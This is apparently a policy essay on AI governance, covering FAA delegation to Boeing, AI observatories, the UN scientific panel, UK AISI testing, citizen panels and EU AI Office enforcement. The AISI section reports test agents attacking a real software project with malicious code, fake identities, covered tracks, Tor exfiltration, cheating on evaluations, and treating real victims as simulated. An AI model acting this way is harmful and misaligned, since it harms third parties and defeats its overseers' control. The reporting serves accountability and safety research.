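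Ending delegation would not have solved every problem. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on protecting the 787 from lightning. Government engineers might also have missed the danger of MCAS if Boeing had described it to them misleadingly. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The failure probably would not have happened without delegation, but delegation caused harm because nobody made sure that important information reached the FAA.

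### The 2020 law and the conditions for sound delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. The act kept delegation but tried to fix the conditions that had made it unsafe.

One of these was commercial pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The law requires the FAA to approve the representatives a company chooses and bars supervisors from interfering with their work, but Boeing still pays and promotes the representatives. The outside auditors proposed for AI companies would have a milder form of the same problem if the companies could choose and pay them.

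The duty to disclose was probably the most valuable change. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and can face penalties if they don't. Previously, no rule required representatives to report serious problems. In 2017 Boeing found that an alert that should warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the first crash.

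The FAA formed its view of MCAS when the system was much weaker, which shows why disclosure has to cover changes as well as the original design. The same would apply to an AI model that evaluators have tested and that later becomes more capable through retraining or new surrounding software.

Some problems are discovered only if employees can safely report them to someone other than their managers. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, warned its general manager that schedule pressure was harming quality and suggested stopping production. Boeing sped up production instead. The law extended federal whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. Regulators' staff also need to be able to speak up. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of those who replied did not expect the agency to deal with safety concerns. However, only a quarter of the staff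 responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

Finally, a regulator has to be able to redo the work it delegates without the company influencing the result. The law stops the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until the agency has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. These checks require engineers. In 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General still doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing, and the FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations. Drawing on whistleblowers' accounts, Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the MAX was awaiting permission to fly again.

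### Boeing gets some of its authority back

In 2019 the FAA took away Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787, after quality problems in production. Boeing kept its general authority to check designs.

In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing fault, which stricter design review would not have caught. The FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, describes a later inspector general audit that found weaknesses in the agency's oversight of 737 and 787 production.

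From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks checking finished aircraft and issuing their airworthiness certificates. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA found the two were reaching similar results, and that in July 2026 it let Boeing certify all its MAX and 787 aircraft again. By then the production limit had risen to 47 a month. The FAA said its inspectors would now have more time to look for defects earlier in manufacturing.

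Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test whether a company deserved its authority back, and regulators elsewhere could copy it. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, so it had a strong incentive to be careful. Occasional unannounced rechecks would give better evidence of how Boeing behaves now that the trial is over.

The FAA also took much longer over new versions of the MAX. It certified the largest, the 737-10, only in October 2026 (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*), though Boeing had once planned to launch it in 2020. Some of the delay arose because Boeing had to correct a fault in the engines' anti-icing system. Airlines could fly older aircraft while they waited, so the extra scrutiny was probably worth the delay.

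## Observatories and public deliberation for AI

No international body can order an AI model out of use the way the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The international bodies that governments have set up since 2023 discuss AI or gather evidence on it, and Britain has a national institute that tests models. Universities, charities and a few companies have also asked panels of ordinary people how AI should behave or how governments should treat it. None of these institutions or panels can stop a company from releasing a model, but some respond to events far faster than the older observatories did.

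### The proposal for a Global AI Observatory

In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed an international body that would give governments the basic facts about AI. They argued that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they don't understand, and that developers keep much of the most important work secret.

Mulgan and colleagues modelled the observatory on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United Nations set up in 1988. The panel's scientists assess published research so that governments can use it to make policy. Mulgan and colleagues wanted the observatory to have the same legitimacy, with member organisations nominating its experts, but to work far faster than the climate panel, which publishes a full assessment only about every six or seven years.

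The observatory would have six jobs:

- keep a standard international database of AI incidents;
- register the AI systems with the largest effects, judged by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake;
- pool data on AI spending, locations and uses;
- run working groups on what AI is doing to jobs, education, the media and health care;
- offer governments policy options and model laws;
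- publish an annual report, with forecasts of technologies likely to arrive in the next two or three years.

The incident database would probably be the most useful of these, because a laboratory in one country could learn from a near miss in another. But the observatory would depend on people to report incidents, and gene therapy researchers seldom did so promptly, even though NIH required it. Mulgan and colleagues suggested rewarding whistleblowers, as the US government does. Rewards would help against deliberate concealment. They also wanted the observatory to set rules for outside access to models, but did not say who would enforce them.

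*The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version by Mulgan and colleagues, drops the pooled data and the model laws and calls for "facts rather than prescriptions". Experts would choose most of the questions, which is almost the opposite of the gene-editing observatory's approach. Citizens would contribute alongside scientists, mainly by helping to track what new systems can do, and the annual report would start the public debate. A registry can show how many schools use an AI tutor, but parents and teachers would still have to argue about whether children should have one.

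Starting with facts was still a reasonable choice for AI, because in 2023 nobody outside a few companies knew what the next models could do. The founders of the gene-editing observatory could take most of the facts for granted, since scientists who edit embryos usually publish their results.

The Carnegie Council, an American nonprofit that works on ethics in international affairs, published a different version with IEEE, an engineers' association, in *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023). This observatory would keep four registries, covering harmful incidents, new and expected applications, the testing and update history of each system, and the origins of data, code and models. Staff would update its reports as close to real time as possible, so that governments could act before serious harm occurred. The registry of testing and update histories would be especially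 useful to countries that cannot test models themselves.

The framework also included a separate body with "limited enforcement powers" to promote compliance with global standards. It did not specify those powers, and its drafters admitted leaving countless questions open. But keeping enforcement out of the observatory was a good idea, because people are more candid with an organisation that cannot punish them. This is why American pilots report near misses to NASA instead of the FAA.

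No one has built a complete observatory. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has tracked AI incidents reported in the news since 2023, and a United Nations scientific panel does some of the remaining work.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same August 2025 resolution. The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. They come from 37 countries, with no more than two from any one country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members serve as individuals and do not represent governments. Their mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing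 it.

The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, ten months after the resolution. It covers subjects from AI capabilities and jobs to human rights and child safety. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may not get it until it is too late. The problem is similar to Collingridge's dilemma of 1980. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Those countries gain the most from a shared assessment because they have no institute of their own to consult.

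Part of the preliminary report soon needed updating. The panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that AI can finish, and expected agents to "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Less than five months later, METR reported that agents were finishing tasks about a work week long. The panel had planned for such changes and is issuing short briefs on particular subjects before it publishes its first full report in 2027, according to UN (2026).

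The first brief came out on September 21, 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's conclusions. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

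The panel took less than four months to produce this analysis, while the WHO committee on genome editing took about 32 months to produce its framework. The comparison somewhat favours the panel, since explaining one incident is a smaller job than writing a framework. The panel released the brief as an unedited advance version so that world leaders would have it at the General Assembly. A rushed brief on a company's accident could be as hard to defend as Ashton Carter's missile-defence paper was for the US Office of Technology Assessment. The panel has no power to demand a company's logs, so it must rely on evidence that others choose to share.

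A second brief followed in November, on what countries need to benefit from AI. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries can benefit without developing frontier models. It also found that users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some less widely used languages. An American or British team testing in English could easily miss this, which is a good argument for a panel with members from Burkina Faso, Latvia and Pakistan.

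### Two days of dialogue a year

At the Global Dialogue, governments discuss the panel's findings, and companies, researchers and campaign groups also take part. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and will meet next in New York in May 2027. It cannot negotiate a treaty, and the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget.

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) warned beforehand against two days of scripted national statements. They wanted the first two meetings to lead to a "roadmap" that governments could negotiate and carry out, including a common framework for testing frontier models. This would be hard to get from a forum designed not to negotiate, though governments could finish a draft elsewhere. Camelli and de Mooij's strongest argument for the Dialogue is that 118 countries were not part of any existing international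 initiative on AI governance.

At the first meeting, participants discussed the panel's findings under four themes. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to the speed of AI development, the concentration of power over AI and the persuasiveness of falsehoods made with it. These priorities are sensible, but naming them did not commit anyone to act on them.

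The UN has therefore separated fact-finding from discussion, and the fact-finders can move faster. The panel could respond in September to an incident from the summer, whereas the Dialogue will not meet again until the following May. The discussion is also mainly among governments and organised interests, as it was on the American office's panels, though ordinary citizens can watch it online.

### The International AI Safety Report

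The governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England had already commissioned a scientific report on a narrower subject, the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio also chairs that report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, and that more than 100 experts contributed. The writers had full discretion over the content. Like the UN panel, they make no policy recommendations.

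An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Between the two full editions, Bengio and the report's lead writers wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that policymakers needed timely evidence and that the field was changing too quickly for one annual report to capture.

They therefore began publishing "key updates", shorter documents on the subjects that had changed most. International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025) came out on October 15, nine months after the full edition, and dealt with new capabilities and their implications for risk. International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. Both came out during the 13 months between full editions.

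Other observatories could easily publish key updates between full editions. Revising one chapter takes fewer people than revising the whole report, and readers can judge the changes against the last full edition. But key updates can only compile existing evidence, so more frequent updates won't reveal a result that companies haven't published and outside testers haven't found.

Mulgan and colleagues thought the greatest danger was a set of unconnected efforts, each too weak to matter. The UN panel and the safety report overlap and compete for some of the same experts' time. Their shared chairman should at least keep the two groups aware of each other's work. The UN panel has a broader membership and covers more subjects, while the safety report can go deeper into the risks of frontier models.

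### What the UK AI Security Institute can see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produces its own evidence. It is a research organisation within the British government's science and technology ministry, and it also provides the secretariat for the safety report. By February 2024 it was testing models before their release. Later that year it tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its American counterpart, since renamed CAISI.

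AISI's staff can test a model before its public release. Developers also let them switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the staff can measure what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. An outside researcher with a normal account usually sees only the filtered version.

UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists the institute's publications, which by 2026 were appearing several times a month. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It also found that models performed better when testers allowed them more computing power, so a test with a tight limit can understate the danger. Another study found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that learned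 of a dangerous ability in a closed model would have perhaps half a year before anyone could download something similar.

AISI can test open-weight models without permission, but to test closed ones it depends on agreements with the developers, which it describes as voluntary. It is not a regulator, so if it found a serious danger, it could tell the developer, warn ministers and publish, but it could not order the company to delay or repair the model. Companies that cooperate get free expert testing and some credibility. But a company could respond to an embarrassing finding by sharing less next time, and AISI would have no legal way to insist. The former US Office of Technology Assessment couldn't stop anything either, but its board could issue subpoenas.

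### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking skills. It did 122 runs across seven models. In each run, an AI agent had to break into the network and find a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and had switched off the cyber filters.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what some of the agents did instead. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted availability. An agent looked up the people who maintained a public software project and submitted malicious code to it. It then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages for other agents working on the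 same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35. The 21% figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. The runs were not independent, because some agents built on what an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also set up the task wrongly in some runs, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The setup error only partly explains the behavior, because agents also went beyond the intended scope in runs where they had the right instructions.

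Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas with no connection to AISI or Anthropic, was the first person to intervene. He warned the maintainer that the code contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent used one of its fake accounts to try to discredit him. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

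The agents' behaviour began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They later worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to clean up what the agent had left and notify the people it had contacted. AISI published its findings on August 4, a week after discovering the attack.

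AISI was reporting partly on its own mistake. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced, even though its purpose is to notice what new models can do. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Because an institute should not be the only judge of its own accident, it is also useful that AISI said it would ask METR for an independent review.

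AISI was not alone in this. On July 30, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A misconfigured test environment run by an outside company caused those incidents.

The deeper explanation came later, on October 23, when AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

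This matters to anyone who relies on model tests, because a developer could dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway. Their results support this advice, since a model that wrongly decides a real person is simulated can do real damage. Within two months of the accident, AISI had a new test based on it. By late September, AISI had also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

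AISI could stop its own runs and change its own rules, but everyone else acted voluntarily. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates the company's own model in detail, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it alongside AISI's investigation. But AISI could not have required Anthropic to investigate, or to change the model if AISI had found the company's answer inadequate. Those powers were less urgently needed in this case because the public could not use Mythos 5 with the filters off. AISI would still have lacked them if a company had already given millions of customers a model that behaved this way.

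### Asking citizens about AI

Citizen panels have mostly considered the use of AI in public services and everyday life. From September to December 2024, IPPOSI, an Irish body that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, ran a citizens' jury on AI in health care. The jury's 24 members reflected the population of Ireland. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reported that the jurors thought AI was "a defining opportunity" for the country but recommended strong laws to ensure the health sector used it ethically.

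A Swiss assembly in November 2025 covered AI more generally. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines 20 proposals from 40 citizens with a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The survey is useful because it lets readers compare the views of people who had studied the subject with those of people who had not. However, an AI research centre is not a neutral organiser, and the old Danish complaint about who picks the experts applies here too.

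No law is known to have resulted from either exercise. The clearest effect of a public dialogue has been on a company. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Divya Siddharth and Saffron Huang, who co-wrote the observatory proposal, worked on the project. Participants used an online system that identifies statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and used it to train a small model. That model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

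Anthropic then added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. This was a small change to a real product, and few of the panels described so far are known to have led to one as definite. But Anthropic chose the question, ran the experiment and decided how much of the answer to use. The participants voted on short statements without hearing or questioning experts, so the exercise was closer to an interactive poll than to a consensus conference.

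Meta tried a more deliberative format the same year. It worked with Stanford University to bring together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for online discussions about chatbots. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. Most accepted chatbots that behave like people, as long as users know what they are talking to. Meta was not obliged to follow the results.

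Several deliberations on AI have ended with a call for further deliberation. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event where 99 people with an interest in AI discussed skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. The resulting report recommends a citizens' assembly. In Ireland, a national assembly on AI was one of 85 recommendations in a parliamentary committee's first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee had to repeat the request in June 2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice chair, a member of that governing party, in support. If the government agrees, the assembly could matter a good deal, since an earlier Irish assembly led to the 2018 referendum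 on abortion.

### Can a citizen panel keep up?

Citizens coped well with genetics at the first Danish consensus conference and on the Cambridge review board, which is encouraging because many people doubt that the public can follow a subject as technical as AI. But the Cambridge board took four months and could draw on many independent biologists who disagreed in public, whereas much of the evidence on frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it.

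A citizens' panel should therefore not have to decide whether Mythos 5 really believed its victims were simulated. AISI's specialists spent nearly three months on that behaviour and found it hard to interpret. Citizens are much better placed to say how much risk they would accept for which benefits, whether a company should be allowed to test dangerous models on the open internet, and who should pay if something goes wrong. Experts have no special authority on those questions. Citizens need accurate facts to answer them, which a body like the UN panel could supply.

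The worry about time is harder to answer, because a panel that meets for longer will understand more but report later. At the 2026 pace, the length of task that AI agents can finish would more than double in the Cambridge board's four months. It would nearly double in the three months or so that the Swiss organisers needed between the assembly and the final report.

How much this matters depends on the conclusion. The Irish jury's call for strong laws on AI in health care does not become wrong when a better model appears, and may become more urgent. But a conclusion that agents are too unreliable to be dangerous could be out of date before it is published. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking participants for conditions instead of verdicts, such as what evidence a company should have to produce before it lets an agent act without supervision.

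Much of the delay also comes before a panel starts, while someone gets approval, raises money, recruits members and writes the briefing material. The Irish committee was still waiting for approval. A standing panel would avoid most of this delay. The German-speaking part of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council with rotating members since 2019, so the idea is practical. Members of a standing AI panel could learn the basics once and reconvene within weeks of an incident. After a year or two they would no longer be typical citizens, so some would have to leave regularly.

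In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, Davies sets out five ways to involve citizens around the world, based on interviews and workshops in 2024. One is an independent global assembly, similar to the one Dryzek and colleagues proposed for genome editing. Another is for citizens to review AI summits and scientific reports. Citizen review is more promising for a fast-moving technology, because the experts already publish on a schedule and citizens could begin with their latest findings. A citizen panel could have reviewed the UN's September brief and said what it wanted governments to do about agents that break into other companies' systems. The Global Dialogue would be an obvious place to present the panel's answer, if governments agreed to reply.

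## The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in 2024. Unlike the UK AI Security Institute, it can demand a company's documents, require access to a model and order the company to take the model off the European market. It has had these powers only since August 2, 2026, and by early December it was known to have used only the mildest, the request for information.

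### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act became law in 2024. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. That chapter applies to "providers", the companies that develop these models and offer them in the EU, wherever they are based. It does not require providers to get approval before selling a model.

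The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its annotated online text of the Act, lists four duties for every provider. A company must document how it trained and tested its model, give useful information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model belongs to the most capable group.

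The Act calls this group "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates training at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of text in the training data). By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

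A developer can calculate a model's training computation before training ends, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Tests of the model's abilities could not give such early warning. But training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied widely with its settings and surrounding software, even though its training was the same. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and according to its guidance, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

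Providers of the most capable models have four further duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against attack.

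The companies do this work themselves. The arrangement resembles the FAA's delegation to Boeing, except that the AI Office doesn't have to approve the product before it goes on sale.

### Five powers

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the office could not punish violations until all five of its formal powers took effect on August 2, 2026. In the meantime, its staff held "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as still the office's "first tool of choice".

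The European Commission's mildest power is to request documents and information. Under *Article 91*, it can ask a company for the records the company has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance, and it sets a deadline for the reply.

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents leave doubts or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can use its own staff or independent experts, and it can ask for access to the source code as well as the finished model.

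Article 93 gives the European Commission the next two powers, which are to require a company to make changes and to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The wording is polite (the Commission "may request" these measures), but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. If a company offers during talks to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This is probably the quickest route to a safer model when the company is willing.

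The fifth power is to impose fines. *Article 101* of the AI Act caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers can also lead to a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

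Under Article 93, the Commission can make a company reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". An office that could not evaluate frontier models well would therefore have trouble ordering a company to make its model safer. The article sets no such condition for making a company withdraw a model, but a court would probably expect similar evidence.

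A withdrawal order would work well against a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not against weights that people had already downloaded. It also would not stop a company from testing the same model in California.

### The first four months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most capable models received extra questions about their additional duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 companies received requests and that some of the questions concerned copyright.

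By then the office had real incidents to examine. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had got into three other organisations' systems during tests. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously linked a possible recall to specific incidents in public.

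In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office thought these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission asked, among other things, how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

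In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It had announced no evaluation, corrective order or fine under these rules.

That is a slow response to a break-in disclosed in July. At the 2026 pace, the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish would more than double in the five months to December. But the office had no powers when the break-in happened, and it used the first of them within weeks. The FAA, which grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, had decades of practice.

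Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The agents escaped during testing, and the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release. But the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. The Commission's argument that the Act applies looks strongest if the company was already selling the model in Europe, and weakest if it never offers the model there. If the courts reject the argument, Europe's regulator will have little authority over the testing stage, when this summer's accidents happened.

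### Staff and political pressure

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. By comparison, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's representatives had about 45 people for one manufacturer, which was too few. The AI Office gets its money from the EU budget rather than from fees like those that support the FDA's drug reviews. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget.

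Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares that such a small staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible, although it would leave less time for copyright and smaller developers. In November a group of European nonprofits, supported by two members of the European Parliament, argued in an open letter that Uuk summarises that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check those declarations.

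Boeing's history supports them, since the FAA had plenty of legal authority over an aircraft whose software it did not understand. The office has set up a secure channel for whistleblowers, which may help, because some Boeing employees had noticed the danger but did not report it to the FAA.

Using the powers against American companies would also create political problems for the EU. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape later enforcement for years.

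### How a thousand people commented on a code

The Act leaves out most of the detail. For example, it requires companies to assess systemic risks but doesn't specify how to test for them. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides this detail. Companies can use the code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and those that don't use it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

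In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that some 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops. They came from companies, universities, campaign groups, publishers and governments, and divided into four working groups. The experts published three drafts before the final version, collecting comments and revising after each one.

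The most detailed account of the process is *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in the EU, and the German organisation LobbyControl. It draws on companies' lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. By the groups' count, more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and the office approved nearly 400 organisations. Model developers, about half of them American, had their own workshops with the experts in charge. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and insiders said these organisations never received the minutes.

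In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand on an online platform and voted on them. The office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves and used emojis to react to what others said. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

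Comments changed the text. The second draft divided risks into those that companies had to examine and "additional risks" that they could consider. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional group, and they did so in the third draft. The drafters also weakened the copyright rules, replacing a duty to carry out "due diligence" on third-party data sets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

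A match between a request and a later draft does not prove that the request caused the change, and the Commission denied favouring anyone. Kroet quotes Regnier's reply that everyone could take part equally and by the same routes, which is hard to reconcile with workshops for only one group. The office had good reasons to meet the developers separately, since they knew how the tests worked and would have to follow the code, but it could still have published the minutes.

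Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were possible. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process. Members of the European Parliament urged Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to reject the code "if necessary", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

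*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the project. Insiders said the consultants mostly prepared meetings and summarised comments. The conflict of interest may therefore have mattered less than it appeared, although a summary can weaken a comment before the drafters read it.

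The companies objected too. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, and Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government wrote to the Commission to object. Much of European industry agreed that the Act and the code went too far, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argued, however, that a strong code could help developers, because insurers can cover a risk more easily once a standard of reasonable care exists.

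The Act had set May 2, 2025 as the deadline for the code. The final version came out on July 10, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### Deliberation or negotiation?

The drafting of the code was mainly a negotiation, though more open than most, and nearly everyone involved represented an organisation with a position to defend. Unlike members of a Danish citizen panel, most participants could not reply to one another, so they had little chance to change anyone's mind.

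The companies also had leverage that nobody else had, because the code was voluntary and they could threaten not to sign. A code without OpenAI or Google would have been nearly useless. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". The independent experts controlled the text, so the process was not simple bargaining, but they had to write something that the largest developers would accept.

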